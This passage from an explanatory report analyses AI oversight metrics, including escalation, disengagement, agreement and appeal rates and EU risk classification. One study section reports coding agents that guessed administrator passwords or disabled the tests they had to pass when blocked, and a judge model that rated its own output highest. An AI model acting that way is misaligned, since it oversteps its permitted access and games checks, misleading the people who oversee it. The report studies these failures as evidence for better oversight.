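| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the gap between the two systems almost disappears. When the researchers used a stricter definition of success that also counted procedural faults as failures, the share of cases sent to review, averaged across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

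Models with better confidence estimates sometimes needed more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence separated its right and wrong answers better, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Qwen reported only a limited set of confidence values, and the nearest usable cut-off sent many more cases to review than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five values and could pass only by sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and failed, because its estimated reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target to show with statistical confidence that the target was met.

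### Whether the reviewer can use the escalation

An escalation may give a reviewer too little information. A note that "further review is needed" counts the same in the escalation rate as one that names the missing document and explains why it matters. Two papers from 2026 measure this difference.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, studied deferrals, in which a model puts off a decision until someone supplies more information or reviews the case. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. A scoring program checked whether each deferral named specific facts about the case and explained why they prevented a decision. It found that 27% of the deferrals did not do both adequately. The model deferred few cases in this test, so the figure is imprecise.

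The researchers then added fixed rules outside the model, such as one that deferred any case with very incomplete data. The share of inadequate deferrals fell to 7%, but the rule-based deferrals used templates that received full marks by design. About 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote were still inadequate. The rules helped by taking clear cases away from the model, whose own explanations did not improve.

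In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. They blocked otherwise solvable repair tasks, for example by making the files read-only, and gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help. A second AI model judged whether each request contained enough information for the person to act on. The table includes five of the eight models and covers only obstacles that required outside help.

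| Model | Runs in which it asked for help | Requests with enough information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 20% | 87% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 asked for help equally often, but only about half of Kimi's requests were complete. Most incomplete requests described the obstacle but left out what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the requests without knowing which model had written them, and it gave its own the highest score.

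The experiment also measured missed escalations more directly than most studies can, because the researchers knew which obstacles needed outside help. In 98.6% of runs without the tool, the agents had enough evidence that they were stuck, yet 34.0% of runs continued until they reached the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. With the tool, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. In ten runs, however, agents with the tool asked for help with temporary faults that would have cleared if they had tried again.

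An escalation can also come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compared chats that an AI system passed to a worker with similar chats that people handled throughout. When the worker had to make up for the system's technical limits, the chats took 19.1% longer but service quality was about the same. When the customer had already become upset, the chats took 40.8% longer and the service was worse. An escalation rate would count both kinds of chat equally.

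### California's disengagement reports

California collected a related measure for self-driving cars from 2014 until 2026. Companies testing these cars on public roads had to report every year how far the cars had driven and how often they "disengaged". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology had detected its own failure or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless cars, the count covered cases in which safety required someone to turn the technology off.

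The count thus combined escalations, in which the car detected a fault and handed over control, with overrides, in which the driver took the wheel because, for example, the car had not detected a cyclist. In that example, the driver has probably also caught a missed escalation. More escalations might mean that the car had become better at recognising its limits, while more overrides might mean that it had become worse.

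The number also depended on the driver and the route. A company that tested in a crowded city centre and told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would report more disengagements per mile than one that tested on quiet roads with more relaxed drivers, even if its cars were better. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted in its announcement of the last annual reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

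The reports also omitted commercial service, because companies had to report disengagements only for miles driven under testing permits. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. As a company moved from testing to carrying paying customers, the public therefore learned less about how often its cars needed someone to intervene.

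The California DMV ended the requirement on 28 April 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), companies had argued that disengagements often happen for routine or precautionary reasons and are less closely connected with safety than other available measures. The DMV agreed and concluded that disengagements were no longer the most meaningful measure of how safely the technology performs. This was a reasonable objection to the total number of disengagements, since a company could lower it by telling its test drivers to wait longer before intervening.

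The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules, under which companies report:

- **System failures:** a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations:** a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
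- **Hard braking:** during testing, a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second.
- **Distance and crashes:** companies report miles driven and collisions.

Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to prepare for the new reports on failures, immobilizations, braking and mileage. The reports on immobilizations and mileage also cover commercial service, the largest gap in the old system. They should include events that the DMV previously learned about only from news reports and social media, such as the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025.

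But the change also removes some useful information. If a test driver prevents a mistake that did not result from a malfunction, the company may have nothing to report, even though the car should have signaled for help and did not. Companies still decide whether a driver took over because of a failure or as a precaution. If a remote worker's advice is enough to get a stopped car moving again, the stop does not count as an immobilization.

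### How often remote staff assist driverless cars

Remote workers who give such advice respond to requests from the car, for example about how to pass a blocked lane, while the car continues to drive itself. They do not usually steer or brake. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers give this advice: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), but five gave figures for the delay in the connection between the car and the worker.

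Markey's report does not give the companies' reasons for withholding the number, but it includes their general defence of remote assistance. All of them maintained that their cars can drive safely without it and would reject dangerous advice. If so, requests for assistance are often routine, and a company with cautious cars would look worse than one whose cars rarely request it. The DMV had accepted a similar argument about disengagements.

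Confidentiality is another serious reason not to disclose escalation rates. A rival that knew how many requests for remote help a company's cars make per mile could estimate how many remote workers the company employs and how close it is to making a profit. California's rules already protect confidential business information in the safety documents that companies submit. Confidentiality is a good argument against publishing each company's figure, but a weaker one against giving it to a regulator, which can keep it confidential, as the CFPB did with Upstart's testing plan.

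One incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that the car will reject bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The incident would count as an escalation because the car had asked for help. A single case cannot establish how often cars act on incorrect advice.

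Markey argued that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without knowing how often they use remote assistance. That frequency would also help in estimating how many workers a larger fleet would need. In a letter asking the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. To judge its safety, a regulator would need to know not only its frequency but also how often the advice was right and how often a car should have asked for help but drove on.

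### When a change in the rate is good or bad news

In its first year, System A escalated 2,000 of 10,000 cases, caught 450 of its 500 errors and had a residual error rate of 0.6%. Suppose it receives another 10,000 cases in the second year and would again get 500 of them wrong. The table gives four possible results for that year.

| Escalation rate | Errors caught | Residual error rate | Interpretation |
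|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 10% | 450 | 50 in 9,000, or 0.6% | Good news: half as many reviews catch the same number of errors |
| Falls to 10% | 225 | 275 in 9,000, or 3.1% | Usually bad news: the system leaves 225 more errors in place |
| Rises to 30% | 490 | 10 in 7,000, or 0.1% | Good news if an error costs more than 25 reviews |
| Rises to 30% | 450 | 50 in 7,000, or 0.7% | Bad news: 1,000 extra reviews catch nothing |

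In the third row, 1,000 extra reviews catch 40 extra errors, or one for every 25 reviews. The extra reviews are worth paying for if an error costs more than 25 times as much as a review. In the second row, the bank saves 1,000 reviews but misses 225 more errors, or about one for every 4.4 reviews saved. That saving is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 4.4 times as much as a review, which is unlikely in a high-stakes use.

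The last row also shows why an organisation should publish the number of missed escalations along with the residual error rate. The system misses 50 errors, as it did in the first year, but the rate is slightly higher because the system now decides fewer cases itself.

The escalation rate may be uninformative if the cases have changed. In a recession, a bank may receive more applications from people with irregular incomes, and its system would then escalate more often without having become better or worse at recognising its own errors. Changing what is counted has a similar effect, so California's new counts of system failures are not comparable with the old disengagement figures. A lower rate also means little if managers have made it a target (an instance of Goodhart's law), because they can reach it by lowering the confidence level below which the system escalates.

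Very high and very low rates are more informative by themselves. If a system escalates every case, as Gemini-3.1-Pro had to do to pass the patient-record test, people still make every decision. If it escalates none, it either made no mistakes or failed to flag any of them, and only checking its decisions can show which.

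## Agreement, override and appeal rates

Agreement, override and overturn rates are more direct evidence of whether an AI system's outputs are right than escalation rates are, but each covers only the cases that someone chose to review or contest.

### Three rates with different denominators

| Rate | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Outputs that a reviewer accepted ÷ outputs reviewed | Outputs that nobody reviewed |
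| Override rate | Outputs that a person with authority changed or rejected ÷ all outputs | Wrong outputs to which nobody objected |
| Overturn rate | Decisions reversed on appeal ÷ decisions appealed | Wrong decisions that nobody appealed |

Suppose a bank's system decides 10,000 loan applications and refuses 3,000. Loan officers review 1,000 of the decisions and change 50. Separately, 60 refused applicants appeal, and the bank reverses 30 of those refusals. The bank can correctly report an agreement rate of 95% of reviewed decisions, an override rate of 0.5% of all decisions and an overturn rate of 50% of appeals, but none of these is the system's error rate.

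A reader could apply the 95% agreement rate to the 9,000 unreviewed decisions only if the bank chose the 1,000 at random and its loan officers were usually right. If the officers picked files that looked odd, the unreviewed decisions are probably better than the reviewed ones. The override rate is only 0.5% mainly because nobody reviewed nine out of ten decisions. Some organisations would divide the 50 overrides by the number of reviewed decisions and report 5%. A reader can learn little from the 30 successful appeals about the 2,940 refused applicants who did not appeal.

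### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company. The patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State and federal laws do not normally allow this. Utah waived its requirements for a trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

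The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, though it is still titled a draft. Under its terms, the system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the old label or pill bottle, and looks up the prescription in the Surescripts database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The contract bars it from starting a new treatment, changing an existing one or renewing controlled substances.

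Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed, with separate rates for acceptances and denials. A single combined rate could hide that a system was wrong about half its denials if it was right about nearly all its acceptances. Doctronic must also send its physicians' observations and redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. It must report complaints and any harmful outcomes it learns of, so the count may miss a patient who reacts badly to a renewed medicine and tells only a family doctor.

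The contract divides the pilot into three phases and names what Doctronic will measure in each.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Named benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between physician and AI; share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
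| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

None of these benchmarks has a number. The contract does not specify how high the agreement rate must be to leave phase one, or how low it must be to end the pilot, although the state can cancel at any time for any reason. Without a target set in advance, officials have to decide what counts as good agreement after seeing the results.

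The contract requires physicians to review every case in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in that phase. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) supported the contract's version, placing clinician review soon after each prescription in phase two and random sampling in phase three. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes a retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients, and Nonalgorithmic still gave the 1,000 figure in November. The 10% figure probably comes from phase three. Unless the director of the state's AI office has amended the plan in writing, physicians must review every case in phase two.

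The accounts also differ on what the 250 refers to. The contract specifies 250 patients, while Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. Counting by group would keep physicians checking for longer, since a rarely requested group could take many months to reach 250.

### The first results, per 100 requests

The state published a data sheet in May with results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations accepted 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system escalated the remaining 28%, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

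Applied to 100 requests, the percentages give this table:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| System escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Out of every 100 cases, the physician and the system would both renew 65.5 and both hold back 19.3, so overall agreement is about 85%. In another 8.7, the system is overcautious and escalates, which takes up patients' time. In the remaining 6.5, the system recommends a renewal that the physician would not yet have approved. These are possible missed escalations, and without a physician the system would have sent those prescriptions to a pharmacy.

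Some of the 85% would occur even if the system had no medical ability. These physicians would have renewed about 74 of the 100 prescriptions, so a program that approved every request without reading it would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

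Chance agreement is how often the system and the physician would agree if they kept their overall rates but decided each case at random. Both would choose renewal with probability 0.72 × 0.742, or 0.534, and both would hold back with probability 0.28 × 0.258, or 0.072, so chance agreement is 0.606. Kappa is therefore (0.848 − 0.606) ÷ (1 − 0.606), or about 0.61. This means the system achieved about 61% of the possible agreement beyond chance, while the program that approved everything would score 0.

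A common scale, which the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, labels kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The Utah figure is on the boundary, and rounding in the published percentages could put it on either side. The labels are conventions and don't reflect how much harm a disagreement might do.

The calculation also assumes that "overly cautious" means the physician would have renewed the prescription, that a request for more information is equivalent to an escalation, and that physicians reviewed all the escalated cases, or at least a representative set of them. Kappa does not correct for physicians who agreed because they had seen the system's recommendation.

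The number of cases is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, but it reports only percentages from the data sheet, as do TechTarget and *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If the results covered 250 requests, for example, the 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 95%. The 69% would be based on only 70 escalations, with an interval of about 57% to 78%.

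### Why the 97% figure flatters the system

Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. This number appears in the data sheet, but it is a more lenient measure than the 91%. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% is the share of recommendations that at least one of the two accepted.

A second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had disagreed with. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Two physicians who each accepted 80% of recommendations at random would reach 96% agreement by this method.

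The published figures allow a rough estimate of what a fairer method would have found. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician accepted 91, and second physicians accepted six of the other nine. If second physicians were as strict as first ones and would also have accepted 91 of the 100, they would have accepted 85 of the 91 that the first physician accepted.

| Rule for counting agreement | Share of recommendations |
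|---|---|
| At least one physician accepts | 97% |
| The first physician accepts | 91% |
| Both physicians accept | 85% (estimate) |

The 97% also covers only recommendations to renew. It leaves out the escalations, where agreement was much lower.

Physicians often disagree among themselves, so a system should not have to match one physician perfectly. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is plausible. Under the assumption above, two physicians would agree with each other about 88% of the time, since both would accept 85 recommendations and both would question three. But a proper test would have two physicians read the same random set of cases, including those the first one accepted.

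All these figures come from Doctronic's own physicians. The company needs high agreement to move to a phase with less review, so it benefits when they accept a recommendation. Outsiders therefore need other evidence of how strict the physicians were, although the incentive does not show that they were lenient, and they questioned one recommendation in eleven. The state has started an independent review, and its slides also list third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot.

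### What physicians could not see

An independent physician might agree with the system and still be wrong, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts has a record of what pharmacies dispensed, but a full health record may also contain recent kidney tests, blood-pressure trends, a hospital's decision to stop the medicine, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking certain antidepressants. If the patient does not mention the diagnosis, the system and the physician will both miss it, and the case will count as an agreement.

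According to the memorandum, ordinary renewals often have the same weakness. A physician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's authorisation. The state's office therefore recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, but not requiring either. This is a reasonable argument against holding the pilot to a stricter standard than other services meet. But it also lowers the value of the agreement rate, because matching physicians who work from incomplete information is a modest achievement.

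The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine, and adding screening questions about bleeding for patients on certain blood thinners. It objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. According to the state's later slides, one drug had been removed from the list and updated terms clarified liability.

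### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

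The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. It added that the system has to escalate complex cases, that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician, and that the state can cancel the pilot. It invited the board to review agreement rates and escalation figures as they arrived.

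The state's main argument holds for phase one but not for later phases. During phase one, whether patients are harmed depends on both the system and the physicians. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Even a much longer record of this kind would not show how the system performs without physicians. The most useful evidence of that is which recommendations physicians stopped, and what would have happened to those patients if the recommendations had gone ahead.

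Doctronic used a published medical risk scale to rate such disagreements for the state, and classed them as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These ratings are reassuring, but they cover only disagreements, and they too came from the company. A 12-month pilot also cannot easily test the board's concern about patients who stay on a poor treatment for years.

Agreement rates from ordinary patients also give little information about people who try to trick the system. The state's status page mentions a report by an outside red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, which found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The state replied that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. This does not fully answer the finding, because a patient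 who lies to get an unsuitable medicine from the permitted list is not a typical user and can still be harmed.

The dispute has since eased. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state and the board have formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### Where the pilot stands

About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The contract ran for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November. Utah has also approved more trials. In October, it signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In the same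 month, another Utah company announced that the state had authorised a pilot of "AI-powered prescriptions", according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

Later data make the early percentages harder to interpret. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and radio station KUER published figures from them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the system received 2,317 refill requests from January through September and completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The earlier data sheet said the system made recommendations in 72% of cases.

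The two figures may have different denominators. Under the contract, a request ends without going to a physician if the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription. Other patients may give up partway through. If the 72% excludes such requests, both figures can be correct, but the one that includes them matters to someone wondering whether the service will renew their medicine. A monthly table that tracked every request from start to finish would show whether this explains the difference.

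Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious escalations. Tuning could add at most about nine renewals per 100 requests, and the system would have to separate those from the 19 that physicians thought it was right to hold back. The 91% and 69% figures describe the system before any such tuning. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law whose commentary TechTarget cites, warned that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may alter it substantially with less scrutiny than it received at first.

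### Automation bias and how to test for it

A high agreement rate can mean that the system is good or that its reviewers are not checking carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily and to look less hard for evidence against it. A physician might read a wrong recommendation and approve it, or fail to look for a drug interaction because the system did not flag one. Reviewers are particularly at risk when the system is usually right, because hours of checking will turn up few errors.

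The agreement rate does not show which of the two explanations is correct. Suppose that two clinics each report 98% agreement and, for simplicity, that their reviewers never reject a correct recommendation.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | All | One in five |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong recommendations that reach patients | None | 8% |

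A clinic can find out which case it resembles by adding, say, 50 recommendations it knows are wrong to the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they reject. Clinic A's reviewers would reject all 50 and Clinic B's about 10. Clinic B could then divide its 2% rejection rate by the 20% catch rate and estimate that 10% of its system's recommendations are wrong. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Airports test screeners in the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

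An error planted in a medical case must not reach a patient if the reviewer misses it. In Utah's first phase, Doctronic could use invented patients and block their prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy. Planting errors would be even easier in phase two. Physicians will then review cases after the prescriptions have gone out, so an invented case could be added to the review queue with no prescription attached.

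Blind second readings test whether the system's recommendation sways physicians. A second physician receives the patient's answers and records but not the recommendation or the first physician's decision. The cases must be a random sample that includes accepted recommendations. If physicians who saw the recommendation accepted it in 91% of cases and blind readers would have renewed only 80% of the same cases, the gap would suggest that the recommendation had swayed the first group. Blind reading takes longer because the reader has to decide from scratch, but a few hundred cases would also provide the comparison between physicians that Utah's slides rely on.

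*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised experiment by Qazi and colleagues, measured how errors in AI recommendations affect physicians' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, were given six written cases to diagnose. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with correct recommendations and 73.3% with the partly wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21).

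Training evidently did not fully protect these physicians from bad AI advice. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from not getting good advice and part from following bad advice. In the second group, half of the recommendations were wrong, a far higher share than reviewers would normally see. If errors were rarer, physicians might trust the system more and catch a smaller proportion of its errors.

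### Appeals against health insurers

People who appeal a decision have a strong reason to look for mistakes, so appeals can reveal errors that an organisation's own reviewers accepted. Prior authorisation in US health insurance is a large-scale example. Doctors must get the insurer's approval before it will pay for certain treatments, and some insurers use AI to help process the requests. The patient or doctor can appeal a refusal.

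In January 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public insurance programmes, issued a rule requiring many insurers to publish figures on prior authorisation every year. It covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid and children's programmes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. Insurers must publish the percentages of standard and urgent requests that they approved and denied, the percentage of standard requests that they approved after an appeal, and how long decisions took. The rule left out medicines and does not require insurers to separate decisions that involved AI from those that did not.

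Nor does the required list include the number of people who appealed, and without it the appeal figure is hard to read. Figures that private Medicare plans had already been sending to CMS show why. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these plans denied 6.4% of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed ones. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

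- the insurer denied 64;
- patients or doctors appealed about 7.5 of those denials;
- the insurer reversed about 6;
- about 56.5 denials stood without an appeal.

The same six reversals are 82% of appeals, about 10% of denials and 0.6% of all requests. An insurer's critic would quote the 82% figure, but the CMS rule, read literally, requires the 0.6% figure, which makes appeals look almost irrelevant.

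An overturn rate of 82% shows a problem with the denials that people appeal, but it does not show that 82% of all denials are wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the true share lower than 82%. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can. A reversal may also mean only that the doctor sent a document that was missing the first time.

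Checking denials whether or not anyone appealed them can narrow that range. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked a random sample of prior authorisation denials that large private Medicare plans had issued in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is not directly comparable with KFF's, which covers a different year and uses a different test. But a 13% error rate among all denials is compatible with an overturn rate above 80% among appeals if most people who appeal were wrongly refused.

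## Risk classifications

A risk class means that something met the conditions of a rule, not that anyone has measured how often it causes harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk whether it is wrong about 1% of applicants or 20%.

A system that is not classified as high-risk can still do serious harm. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that assesses only companies' accounts is not high-risk, because the Act's entry on credit covers only natural persons (human beings). Yet wrongly refusing credit to a small firm could close it and leave its owner and staff without their incomes.

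### Four things that people classify

| What receives the class | Example of a scheme | Condition for a high class | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | EU AI Act | The intended purpose matches a listed use, and no exemption applies | The developer |
| A use | US federal "high-impact" inventories | The output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | The agency using the system |
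| A model's capabilities | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The model can carry out specified dangerous tasks | The developer |
| An incident | California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models | The event caused specified harm, such as an injury after a theft of model weights | The developer, at first |
| A single case | The NCC MERP index of medication errors | The error reached a patient and did harm | A reviewer, often at the hospital |

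The same model can be in a high class under one scheme and a low class under another, because some schemes rate a model's capabilities and others rate how it is used. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, but a bank's use of it to draft holiday greetings is not high-risk. Using a small model to score borrowers is high-risk, even though the model cannot hack anything.

The US inventories follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Federal agencies list their uses of AI every year and mark the high-impact ones. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular one does not meet the definition. That decision depends largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the agency's action. An agency could argue that a benefits score is not, because the official also considers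 other documents. That argument would fail under the EU Act, where adding a human reviewer does not remove a use from the list of high-risk uses.

Capability levels depend on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reported that Astra had reached it. These claims differ because tests can fail to rule out a capability without demonstrating it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give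 dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out.

The NCC MERP index rates what happened to the patient. Its nine categories range from circumstances that could lead to an error to errors that may have contributed to a death. Doctronic's ratings of disagreements in Utah are harder to assign because physicians had stopped those renewals, so someone had to judge what would have happened if they hadn't.

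### The EU test, step by step

A developer classifies its own system before putting it on the market. Nobody has to approve the result first.

1. **Check the product route.** A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. The exemption in step 4 is not available on this route.
2. **Check the list of uses.** Annex III of the Act names eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. A system is on the list if the purpose its developer intends for it matches one of them.
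3. **Check for profiling.** A listed system that evaluates personal aspects of people, such as their health, reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk.
4. **Check the exemption.** A listed system that does no profiling is exempt if it meets any one of four conditions.
5. **Check what it connects to.** A module loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.
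6. **Record the result.** A developer that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

The four conditions are easiest to understand from the Commission's examples, some of which the table shortens.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
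| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Replacing a completed assessment without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

The Act describes exempt systems as ones that pose no significant risk of harm. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a system qualifies by meeting one of the conditions, even if some risk remains, and no separate risk assessment follows. Even a "not high-risk" classification is therefore based on the system's task rather than on a measurement of harm. The Commission adds that developers must interpret the conditions narrowly and that an exempt system should not materially influence the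 outcome of a decision.

These guidelines are a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The final version will not be binding either, since the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act. The Commission had proposed that developers should no longer have to register exempt systems. Legislators kept registration, which they called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entry. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry still gives the developer's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the developer relies on for the exemption. The earlier text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces,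 also required a short summary of the developer's grounds and a list of the countries where the system was available.

The legislators wanted to cut costs for systems they consider low-risk. A company's own summary would not have been strong evidence, but it was the only reasoning the public would have seen. An outsider can now learn that a developer claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why the developer thinks so. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

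The amendment also narrowed the product route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

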